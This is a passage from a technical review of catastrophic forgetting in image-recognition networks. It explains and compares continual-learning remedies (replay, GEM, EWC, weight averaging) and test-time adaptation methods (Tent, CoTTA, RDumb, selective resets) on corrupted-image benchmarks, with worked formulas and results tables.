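Suppose the network has finished training on blur and now trains on uniform noise. Let $g_{\text{noise}}$ be the gradient of the loss on noisy photographs, which gives the direction in the space of weights where that loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights $\theta$ a small step the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{noise}}$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, so the effect on the blur loss is approximately

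$$L_{\text{blur}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{blur}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{blur}}\cdot g_{\text{noise}}$$

Learning about noise also lowers the loss on blurred photographs if the product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the product is negative.

A network with only two weights might have the gradients $g_{\text{noise}}=(2,1)$ and $g_{\text{blur}}=(-1,1)$. Decreasing the second weight would lower both losses, but decreasing the first would lower the noise loss and raise the blur loss. The dot product is $-2+1=-1$, so a training step on noise with $\eta=0.1$ raises the blur loss by about 0.1. A similar conflict could arise in a real network with a filter that amplifies faint detail. The filter may help with a blurred photograph, but it would also amplify noise, so training on noise would tend to weaken it.

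In mixed training, each batch contains photographs of both kinds and the gradient is an average over them, so a step is unlikely to seriously harm performance on either. In sequential training, the batch contains no blurred photographs, so the procedure never calculates $g_{\text{blur}}$ and cannot avoid steps that conflict with it. Each step does little damage, but the damage accumulates over thousands of steps.

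### Replay

The most direct remedy, called replay, is to keep some images from earlier tasks and add them to later batches. This restores the missing gradient, but only to the extent that the stored images represent the old task. Rusak's team did something similar when they kept old versions of their noise generator.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used stored images in a different way. Their method, GEM, calculates the gradient for each earlier task from its stored images and checks whether the next step conflicts with any of them. If it does, GEM replaces the step with the closest one that conflicts with none. For a single earlier task, the corrected gradient is

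$$\tilde g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

In the two-weight example, this gives $(1.5,\,1.5)$. A step in the opposite direction still reduces the noise loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the blur loss unchanged.

The main drawback of replay is storage, which grows with the number of tasks. A small memory can also limit accuracy. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on CIFAR-100's categories in twenty groups, GEM's final accuracy rose from 48.7% with a memory of 200 images to 65.4% with 5,120. Privacy rules may also forbid keeping old images. Artificial degradations are easier to handle, because software can reapply the old blur or noise to any available clean photographs. This does not work for degradations that nobody has a formula for, such as those from a scratched lens or a particular kind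 of fog.

### Elastic weight consolidation

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to protect old skills without keeping any old images. They compare their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that mattered more to the old task. The idea comes from the brain, where connections important for a learned skill become less changeable.

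For an old task A and a new task B, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss as

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2$$

$L_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty on changing the weights. The importance $F_i$ measures how sensitive the network's log-probabilities are to weight $i$. It is their squared gradient with respect to that weight, averaged over a sample of the old training images. Two hundred images were enough in that paper's experiments on CIFAR-10.

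Suppose $\lambda=2$ and two weights have importances of 4 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds $4\times0.25=1$ to the loss, while moving the second by 0.5 adds only 0.025. Training on the new task will therefore mostly change the second weight.

EWC stores the old value and the importance of every weight. A more exact version would also record how pairs of weights matter together. *Continual Learning* (2020) explains that EWC leaves out the pairs and keeps one importance value per weight. For a network with 27 million weights, that means 27 million importance values instead of about 730 trillion. Without the pairs, the penalty can miss the harm from changing two weights at once when changing either one alone would be harmless.

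The original derivation of the penalty covers two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Huszár questioned in 2018 whether the same penalty suits more than two. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest either adding a separate penalty for each earlier task or combining the penalties into one. In both cases, each new degradation adds to the number of weights held close to their earlier values, which leaves the network less freedom to learn the next one.

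Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared the methods on handwritten digits rotated by twenty different angles, with each angle as a separate task with 1,000 training images. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Training | One pass through each task | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| All angles mixed | 83% | 89% |
| One angle after another | 53% (−8 points) | 43% (−40 points) |
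| One after another, with EWC | 55% (−19 points) | 61% (−11 points) |
| One after another, with GEM | 86% (+5 points) | 89% (−2 points) |

Without a remedy, training longer on each angle made the final result worse, because the network overwrote more of what it had learned about the other angles. GEM did as well as mixed training, while EWC recovered only part of the lost performance. Plain training took 11 seconds, GEM took 135, and EWC took 169.

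This test changes the appearance of the images but keeps the categories the same, as a sequence of degradations would. But it used simple images of digits and a small network without convolutional filters. The test is good evidence about how forgetting works, but we can't use it to estimate with much confidence how much a ResNet-50 would forget about one kind of noise after training on another.

### Averaging the weights

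A third approach works after training has finished. The engineer first repairs the network by training it on a degradation that it handles badly, then averages the weights from before and after:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Ilharco and colleagues studied this kind of repair in 2022. A larger $\alpha$ keeps more of the repair but moves the network further from the old one.

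Moving the weights only part of the way from $\theta_{\text{before}}$ to $\theta_{\text{after}}$ can give a larger share of the improvement on the new images than of the damage on the old ones. Suppose the loss on the old images is quadratic with its minimum at $\theta_{\text{before}}$, and the loss on the new images is quadratic with its minimum at $\theta_{\text{after}}$. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way then causes $\alpha^2$ of the full damage on the old images and leaves $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the improvement on the new ones still to be made. Halfway, the network suffers a quarter of the damage and keeps three quarters of the improvement.

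Real losses need not have this shape. Averaging two good networks can produce a bad one, because the layers of a network depend on one another and a blend of two sets of filters may not do the job of either set. The method is most promising when the repair changes the weights only slightly. It needs no old images during training and adds no computation when the network is in use, but the engineer needs a copy of the old weights and some test images, both old and new, to choose $\alpha$.

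Unlike EWC, averaging pulls every weight back by the same proportion, whether or not that weight mattered to the old skill. Both methods, like replay, mainly protect what the network has already learned. None of the three includes a term that rewards accuracy on a degradation that has not yet appeared.

If replay worked perfectly, sequential training would do about as well as mixed training. But with mixed training, C1 and C2 reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out of training, compared with 90% in the milder test by Yin and colleagues. Even a network that forgets nothing may therefore handle a new degradation well or badly, depending on which degradations it has learned and how. For lifelong learning to do better than data augmentation, learning in sequence would itself have to help.

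### Sequences of visual domains

Volpi, Larlus and Rogez (2020), in *Continual Adaptation of Visual Representations via Domain Randomization and Meta-learning*, came closer to the proposed test by keeping the categories fixed and changing the visual domain (the general appearance of the images). In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned digits from four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In another, a network pretrained on ImageNet learned seven categories from sketches, then cartoons, paintings and photographs.

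They expected a network to forget less if the next domain required smaller changes to its weights. They could not choose the next domain, so they heavily altered the current training images to make it more likely that the next domain would resemble something the network had already seen. For the digits, the alterations included colour changes, rotation and noise.

The table shows accuracy on the first domain in each sequence after training on all four. Replay used 100 stored images per domain.

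| Training | MNIST, learned first | SVHN, learned first | Sketches, learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain after another | 83.7% | 54.0% | 73.0% |
| With altered images | 83.4% | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| With altered images and EWC | 87.2% | 73.3% | 84.8% |
| With replay | 93.2% | 74.4% | 88.1% |
| With replay and altered images | 93.9% | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| All domains together | 99.3% | 89.9% | 93.6% |

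Altering the images raised final accuracy on SVHN by 18 points but made almost no difference to MNIST when MNIST came first. The gain on SVHN probably came mostly from less forgetting and partly from learning it better to begin with. When SVHN was the last domain in the sequence, and the network had no time to forget it, altered images still raised accuracy from 86.9% to 91.4%.

Replay worked at least as well as altering the images in all three cases, even though the 100 stored digits were only 1% of each training set. Combining the two worked better than either alone. EWC added little when used with altered images, and Volpi and colleagues detected no significant benefit from it when the images were unaltered.

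In lifelong learning, training on altered images can prepare a network for new conditions, and this better forward transfer can also reduce forgetting. A network that is already fairly accurate under new conditions has less to change when it trains on them. This explanation fits the results, but Volpi and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved.

They also designed a training method that rehearses the arrival of a new domain. Let $x$ be a training image and $t(x)$ an altered version. The method first works out what the weights would become after one step of training on the altered version:

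$$\hat\theta = \theta - a\,\nabla L(t(x);\theta)$$

It then chooses the real step so as to reduce three losses together:

$$L(x;\theta) + \beta\,L(x;\hat\theta) + \gamma\,L(t(x);\hat\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the current domain. The second is the loss on that domain after the imagined step, so reducing it makes the network less likely to forget. The third makes the network quicker to adapt. This method, which Volpi and colleagues call Meta-DR, raised final accuracy on MNIST to 92.0%, almost as high as with replay, without storing old images. On SVHN it reached 73.8%, only slightly better than training on altered images alone.

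Protecting an old skill can make the next one harder to learn. With the second term alone, the network kept 94.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 89.7% with the third alone. But its accuracy on SVHN, the last domain in that sequence, was 89.5% with the second term and 91.9% with the third.

Volpi and colleagues call the third term "forward transfer", but their tables give accuracy after the network has trained on every domain, including the new ones, so the term does not match Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition. The experiments show that a network can learn one visual domain after another with much less forgetting, but they do not measure how well it copes with a domain before training on it.

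In another experiment, the network learned to label every pixel in simulated street scenes as the weather changed, for instance from clear to fog to cloud. Altered images again reduced forgetting, but by less when conditions changed only from clear weather to sunset and then to morning. Each stage also used a different simulated town, so the results don't show how much of the forgetting came from the weather and how much from the new streets and buildings.

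### From blurred to sharp images

Human infants naturally go through a sequence of this kind, as their vision is very blurry at birth and sharpens over the first few years. Vogelsang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that this may be useful, because a visual system that cannot yet see fine detail has to combine information over larger areas. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) report in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* that Vogelsang's group also found that face-recognition networks did better, and responded to larger parts of the image, when their training started with blurred pictures.

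Achille and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same year. They found that blurring images early in training permanently lowered a network's accuracy, much as covering a kitten's eye early in life can permanently damage its vision. Both findings can be true, since a network could become less accurate on sharp images but more robust to degraded ones.

Raj and colleagues tested this on general object recognition. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 on strongly blurred images for 13 epochs, on mildly blurred images for 27, and on sharp images for the remaining 160. The network lost accuracy on blurred images after the switch to sharp ones, so they added replay, which mixes images at earlier blur levels into each later stage in proportion to how long the earlier stages lasted. In the last stage, 80% of the images were sharp, 13.5% mildly blurred and 6.5% strongly blurred.

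The table gives error rates on clean images and on the fifteen standard degradations. The second column is a plain average, without AlexNet as a baseline.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Blurred to sharp, with replay | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| A fifth of images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Strongly blurred, then sharp, no replay | 20.21% | 23.52% |
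| Sharp to blurred | 14.95% | 35.98% |

Starting with blur lowered the error on degraded images by 7 points. The network also did better on most of the noise and weather types, which it had not trained on, but worse on brightness and contrast. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' findings on training that discourages the use of fine detail. The gain was smaller on a hundred ImageNet categories, where a ResNet-50's error on degraded images fell from 51.9% to 49.0% while its error on clean images rose from 11.0% to 16.0%.

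The order of training seems to matter much less than the blur itself. Mixing blurred images in throughout training gave a result within 0.44 points of the developmental sequence. That difference is too small to rely on, because Raj and colleagues report an error of 18.78% for the same sequence in another table, where they averaged three runs. The sequence also used more blurred images, 36% overall compared with 20% in the mixed training, because it blurred every image in the first 40 epochs and a fifth of those in the other 160.

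The result for the reverse order has a similar problem, though it looks like stronger evidence. That network spent 160 of its 200 epochs on the strongest blur, while the network trained in the developmental order spent 160 mainly on sharp images. The amount of blur changed along with the order, so the 18-point difference does not measure the effect of order alone.

Raj and colleagues attribute the poor results of the run without replay to catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting might explain errors on blurred images, but it does not easily explain a 20% error on clean images, since the network trained only on clean images for its last 180 epochs. Another possible cause is damage from the early blur, as described by Achille and colleagues, though a 15-point rise in error is surprisingly large after only 20 epochs of blur.

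*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* had also found little benefit in moving from blurred to sharp images instead of mixing them. A convincing test would train two networks on the same blurred and sharp images, one in a developmental order and the other in a random order. Until such a test shows a clear difference, ordinary data augmentation best explains the robustness gained from these sequences.

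### Restoring images

Researchers have also studied sequences of actual degradations in image restoration, where the network outputs a cleaned-up image instead of a category. Ashrafee and Krawczyk (2026), in *Restoring Without Forgetting*, trained networks on noise, motion blur, rain, haze and low light, in that order. They applied all five to the same clean photographs so that only the degradation changed.

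They measured quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, and a mean squared error of $\mathrm{MSE}$ between the restored image and the original, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A gain of 10 decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth of its previous value. The table shows results for Restormer, a transformer designed for image restoration. Forgetting is the average drop in quality from just after each stage to the end of training.

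| Training | Final quality | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One degradation after another | 13.6 dB | 22.1 dB |
| With EWC | 12.0 dB | 14.4 dB |
| With Learning without Forgetting | 17.6 dB | 3.0 dB |
| With a separate adapter for each | 28.9 dB | 0 dB |
| All degradations together | 26.7 dB | not applicable |

EWC reduced forgetting but produced worse final images than plain sequential training. This can happen because a network that never learns a task well has little to forget, so a low forgetting score alone doesn't mean the training worked. The problem is clearer with Learning without Forgetting on NAFNet, a convolutional network, where forgetting was only 0.2 decibels but final quality was a poor 18.1 decibels.

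Ashrafee and Krawczyk's method avoids forgetting by freezing the weights of a Restormer network already trained to remove noise. For each new degradation, it trains an adapter, a set of small extra layers with about 1 million weights, compared with 27 million in Restormer. All four adapters together add less than 15% to the size of the network.

The method then chooses an adapter for each image by comparing simple statistics of the network's early responses with the averages for each degradation and taking the closest match. The figure of 28.9 decibels applies only if this choice is always right. On artificial test images, the automatic choice was right 79.7% of the time and lowered the result by 2.0 decibels, which would remove nearly all of the lead over training on everything together. On 3,465 images from existing test sets, including real blurred photographs, it was right 89.5% of the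 time, but for only 7 of 15 low-light images.

This method automates the engineer's switching between stored specialists, so it has no adapter for a new degradation until someone trains one. Ashrafee and Krawczyk found that the wrong adapter can still help. For example, the one for rain cleared much of the haze from a photograph. But even the correct adapter did badly on one set of images with heavier rain than it had trained on, scoring only 16.9 decibels.

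Restoration results also cannot substitute for recognition results. A restoration network has to rebuild every pixel, while a recognition network can ignore most of them, so the amount that training on one degradation harms performance on another may differ greatly between the two. Ashrafee and Krawczyk did not test whether restoring a photograph makes it easier for a recognition network to classify or adds artefacts that mislead the network.

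### New categories and new degradations

In much of the research on lifelong learning, the categories change from stage to stage instead of the appearance of the images. In class-incremental learning, a network might learn ten kinds of object, then ten others, until it has to choose among a hundred. This is partly a different problem from learning a sequence of degradations, where every stage includes all the categories. A class-incremental network that learned about cats in the first stage and lions in the last may never have had to tell them apart during training.

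In *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*, Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten categories. With iCaRL, a method that stores old images, final accuracy was 49.4% when the network had to choose among all hundred categories, but 82.9% when it chose only among the ten in the object's group. Some of this gap arises because choosing among ten options is easier than choosing among a hundred, but confusion between groups is a large part of the problem. A method's ranking in class-incremental tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would handle a sequence of degradations.

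Kundargi and colleagues also tested their networks on degraded images. Their method, SACK, trains the network more on new categories that resemble those it has already learned, early in each stage. Adding SACK to iCaRL raised final accuracy on clean images by about one point.

On images with low contrast, frost or JPEG compression, the version with SACK was often 3 to 5% more accurate at mild and moderate levels, but there was almost no difference at the strongest level. The degradations appeared only in the test, so the network could not have learned or forgotten them. The result suggests that a better way of learning categories can slightly improve robustness, but it is not evidence about learning degradations in sequence. It also comes from only three degradations, none of them noise or blur.

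None of these experiments on domains, blur, restoration and new categories compared networks with people. The human data from 2018 would allow this comparison for blur and uniform noise, and the adults in Huber's study provide a small reference for salt-and-pepper noise. One network could train on the three-stage sequence and another on the same images in mixed order. If the first came closer to human accuracy on eidolon images, which neither had trained on, that would directly support what Geirhos and colleagues proposed.

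## Adjusting a network to new degradations during use

Teaching a network one degradation after another requires collecting labelled images of each and retraining the network. A car that drives into fog records thousands of foggy images, but they have no labels. Test-time adaptation uses such unlabelled images to adjust the network during use, so developers don't have to anticipate each degradation. Most current methods build on three techniques published between 2020 and 2022.

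### Recomputing normalisation statistics

In 2020 Schneider and colleagues showed that a network can improve on degraded images without any further training. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each filter's responses on a standard scale. For a response $z$, the layer computes

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed averages from the training photographs. Schneider's method calculates them afresh from each batch of test images.

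Suppose a filter responds with 4 where its pattern is present and 0 where it is absent, and the two cases are equally common. The mean and standard deviation are both 2, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the normalization layer outputs 1 and −1. If fog changes the responses to 4 and 3, the old statistics give outputs of 1 and 0.5, which are hard to tell apart. The foggy batch has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and normalizing with these values restores the outputs to 1 and −1.

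The correction is perfect here because the fog shrank and shifted all the responses in the same way. Noise adds a different random amount at each position, which no common shift or rescaling can remove. The method also needs a varied batch. If every image in the batch contained the pattern, the new mean would be close to 4 and the layer would subtract most of the evidence for the pattern.

*Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) reports that new normalization statistics lowered ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 82.0% to 68.6%. The error fell only to 74.6% when the statistics came from the last eight images. People in the 2018 experiments saw one image at a time, with mild and severe levels of degradation in random order, so their robustness did not depend on a long run of similar images.

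### Minimising entropy

Tent, published in 2021, recomputes the statistics and also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during use. Without labels it cannot calculate the usual loss, so it minimises the entropy of the network's prediction for each image:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to category $i$. Entropy is low when the network is confident, and confident predictions are correct more often on average.

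Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, work out how this loss acts on the category scores $z_i$, the numbers that the network turns into probabilities. Their terms combine to give

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(\ln p_i+H)$$

Suppose a network given a noisy photograph assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "bottle". The entropy is about 0.90. The formula raises the score for "cat" by 0.23 and lowers the scores for "dog" and "bottle" by 0.09 and 0.14. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the probabilities would become 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

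This helps if the photograph shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the network becomes more confident in its mistake. Because all images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the network also becomes more likely to classify the next noisy dog as a cat, which leads to another update in the same direction. The entropy reaches its minimum of 0 if the network gives the same answer to every image with complete certainty, so the formula does not prevent the network from collapsing into a single category.

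Ma and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. When they adapted it to Gaussian noise using equal numbers of images from each category, its answers still drifted towards a few easy categories. They also note that the push shrinks to zero as a probability approaches 1, so less certain predictions, which are wrong more often, influence the weights more than nearly certain ones.

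### A slowly averaged teacher

CoTTA (2022) was the first method designed for conditions that keep changing. It runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions, which CoTTA averages over several altered copies of the image. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

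In this formula, $\beta$ is a fixed setting, usually 0.999, so one bad step by the student barely affects the teacher. As a second safeguard, CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, so each weight goes about 1,000 steps between resets on average.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that averaging delays errors but does not remove them. After $n$ steps, the original network's share of the averaged teacher is $\beta^n$. With $\beta=0.999$, this is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from the student, including its mistakes, which the teacher then passes back to it.

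### Fifteen corruptions without notice

The standard continual test starts with a network trained on clean photographs. The network then receives images with ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types at severity 5, one type after another, with no signal when the type changes. It must classify each batch as it arrives and may adapt throughout the test.

Döbler and colleagues ran this test on existing methods and on their own, Robust Mean Teacher. Theirs is a teacher-student method with a different loss. If $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the loss is

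$$L=-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$$

The first term is the usual one, and the second gives confident predictions more influence, which partly corrects the imbalance Ma and colleagues describe. The method also pulls each image's internal features towards the average features of the nearest training category.

In a gradual variant of the test, each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the next one begins. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates. The Robust Mean Teacher in the table uses no training photographs during the test, although it needs some beforehand.

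| Method | Gaussian noise (first) | JPEG compression (last) | All fifteen | Severity 5 in the gradual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 97.8% | 68.6% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| New normalisation statistics | 85.0% | 59.8% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 81.6% | 53.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| CoTTA | 84.7% | 46.0% | 62.7% | 43.1% |
| Robust Mean Teacher | 77.9% | 46.9% | 59.8% | 41.5% |

All the methods helped, and the two teacher-student methods had error rates 18 to 20 points lower at severity 5 when the severity rose gradually. Practice on mild corruptions may have prepared the network for severe ones, but the gradual test also gives the network nine stages of adaptation per corruption instead of one. ImageNet-C applies all five severities to the same photographs, so the network may also have already seen milder versions of the test images.

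Tent did much worse on CIFAR-100 images with another convolutional network, ResNeXt-29. Its error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, where the unadapted network's error was 41.2%.

The ImageNet-C test is probably too short to reveal the same problem in slower methods. It usually contains 5,000 images for each of 15 corruptions, or about 1,170 batches of 64 in total. At the end of the test, the original network's weights would still make up about 31% of an averaged teacher.

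### Longer tests and periodic resets

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two corruptions. One weakens by a quarter of a severity level at a time while the other strengthens, so that Gaussian noise, for example, gradually gives way to motion blur.

Some mixtures are harder than others, so a drop in accuracy could be mistaken for a failure of adaptation. Press and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on every mixture, using more than 463 million corrupted images, and chose sequences along which it stayed near 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard). Each level has nine runs, with three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions.

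A run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the longest version of the fifteen-corruption test. They all come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average, with different crops and corruptions.

Press and colleagues compared eight existing methods with a simple one of their own, RDumb. RDumb adapts the network with ETA, a version of Tent that ignores uncertain predictions and those too similar to the average of earlier ones. RDumb also resets the network to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates (100 minus the published accuracy). EATA adds a penalty to ETA, much like EWC's, for moving the weights away from their original values.

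| Method | Fifteen corruptions, 750,000 images | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 65.9% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| New normalisation statistics | 68.5% | 57.4% | 72.1% | 93.2% |
| Tent | 84.4% | 96.1% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| CoTTA | 66.0% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| ETA | 56.2% | 58.6% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| EATA | 58.2% | 51.8% | 64.6% | 91.3% |
| RDumb | 53.5% | 50.7% | 61.1% | 90.4% |

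Tent, CoTTA and three methods not in the table ended up worse than the unadapted network at every level of CCC. ETA ended up worse on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard, although it had looked stable on the shorter test. EATA was no worse than the unadapted network with ResNet-50, but with ViT-B/16 its error on CCC-Medium was 61.5%, compared with 58.0% without adaptation. Of the eight methods, only recomputing the normalisation statistics, which carries nothing over from one batch to the next, never did worse than no adaptation.

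RDumb had the lowest error in every column, though its lead over EATA on CCC-Hard was smaller than the variation between runs. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, however, RDumb did slightly worse than no adaptation, with an error of 92.0% compared with 90.7%.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. Starting from the original weights, it reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps. Resetting every 1,000 steps therefore causes a short period of poor adaptation but removes errors before they build up.

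### Retaining the ability to adapt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, describe the long decline as a loss of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. They measure plasticity as accuracy, so their results don't show whether a network has stopped learning or is still learning, but from wrong answers.

In their comparison of reset intervals on about 900,000 images from CCC-Medium, resetting Tent every 750 steps lowered its error from 84.1% to 60.7%. EATA's error without resets was 60.9%, so periodic resets helped Tent about as much as EATA's filters and penalty did. Resetting EATA every 750 steps lowered its error to 56.9%, but resetting it every 50 steps raised it to 64.7% because the network had too little time to adapt.

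Wang and colleagues avoid a fixed interval by watching how often the network changes its answer to the same images from one step to the next. These changes become rarer as the network settles. When they increase again, the method replaces the weights with a mixture of the adapted and original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=0.2\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}+0.75\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

With ResNet-50, the error was 48.8% on CCC-Easy, 57.8% on CCC-Medium and 87.1% on CCC-Hard, between 1.9 and 3.3 points lower than RDumb's. Most of this improvement seems to come from better timing, because turning off the mixing in a smaller test lowered accuracy by only half a point.

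Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for signs of collapse in the answers themselves. They average the network's outputs over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities $\hat p_i$, and calculate

$$C=\sum_i \hat p_i\ln\hat p_i$$

This number rises when the answers concentrate on a few categories. If it exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers if the excess is large. A penalty based on EWC then pulls important weights back towards the values they had on earlier corruptions.

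Lim and colleagues combined this with ROID, a method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. The table gives error rates on CCC.

| Network and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | 66.1% | 83.1% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50, ROID | 50.1% | 59.5% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 50.3% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with selective resets | 48.6% | 57.2% | 77.8% |
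| ViT-B/16, no adaptation | 45.1% | 58.3% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ROID with selective resets | 38.5% | 46.5% | 71.9% |
| ViT-B/16, REM | 33.8% | 42.0% | 89.0% |

The paper reports a 44.12% improvement on CCC-Hard, but this is a relative gain. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 15.4% to only 22.2%. With ViT-B/16, another entropy-based method, REM, was more accurate than selective resetting on the first two levels but less accurate than the unadapted network on the third. Selective resetting is therefore safer when conditions may become very bad, but it is not always more accurate.

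Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher's weights ($\beta=1$) and let only the student adapt, although both networks still recomputed their normalisation statistics. When the fifteen corruptions repeated twenty times, a student trained with CoTTA's loss alone had an average error of 92.1% with an averaged teacher and 68.7% with a frozen one. With a loss from another method, AdaContrast, the errors were 77.9% and 63.1%, respectively.

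Freezing the teacher prevented collapse in these tests. But 68.7% is almost exactly what Döbler and colleagues got by updating only the normalisation statistics, so the student may have learned little of value with CoTTA's loss. Slowing the teacher's updates further, to $\beta=0.9999$, worked better than freezing it over twenty repetitions of the sequence but much worse over a hundred, so a method's ranking can depend on the length of the test.

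### Whether earlier corruptions help with later ones

A method can avoid collapse without being a lifelong learner. A lifelong learner should also show forward transfer, meaning that after adapting to several corruptions, it handles the next one better than a network starting from its original weights. Recomputing normalisation statistics cannot produce forward transfer, because the statistics from each batch replace those from the previous one.

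Döbler and colleagues found that the order of corruptions matters to methods that keep their changes. A teacher-student network with their loss averaged 51.5% error on the fifteen severity-5 sets when they ran from easiest to hardest, and 63.5% in the reverse order. Both runs used the same corruptions at the same severity, so the amount of adaptation cannot explain the difference. It is unclear from the averages whether starting with easy corruptions improved results on the hard ones, which would be forward transfer, or starting with hard corruptions worsened results on the easy ones.

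In a closer test, Ma and colleagues ran the same methods on the fifteen corruptions twice, once resetting the network to its original weights before each corruption and once carrying the adapted weights over to the next. AdaDEM, their version of entropy minimisation, gives confident predictions more influence and works against categories that the network has been favouring. The table again gives error rates.

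| Network and method | Fresh start for each corruption | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tent | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50, AdaDEM | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B/16, Tent with plain gradient steps | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| ViT-B/16, Tent with the Adam optimiser | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| ViT-B/16, EATA | 37.8% | 35.1% |
| ViT-B/16, EATA with AdaDEM | 34.7% | 33.6% |

(Ma and colleagues give ResNet-50 an error of 68.5% without adaptation. That matches the figure Press and colleagues report for new normalisation statistics, so their baseline probably includes them.)

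For ResNet-50, carrying over changes from earlier corruptions did more harm than good. For ViT-B/16, the result depended on the adaptation method and the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Tent gained 5.5 points from continuing with one rule and lost 4.2 with the other. The gains are the best evidence here that the benefits of adapting to unlabelled images can accumulate, but they may come from longer adaptation in general or from seeing the same photographs again under a new corruption. A comparison network that spent the same time adapting to other photographs with a single corruption would help to separate these explanations.

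Lim and colleagues tested adaptation to recurring corruptions by repeating four types twenty times. They chose the types on which the unadapted ResNet-50 was less than 10% accurate. Judging by Döbler's error rates, these were the three noises and low contrast. ROID's error fell from 64.7% on the first visit to 62.0% on the twentieth. With selective resets, the error fell from 64.3% to 57.0%, while with full periodic resets it barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. The network with selective resets had retained something useful, but it improved on corruptions it had already encountered, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle a new type.

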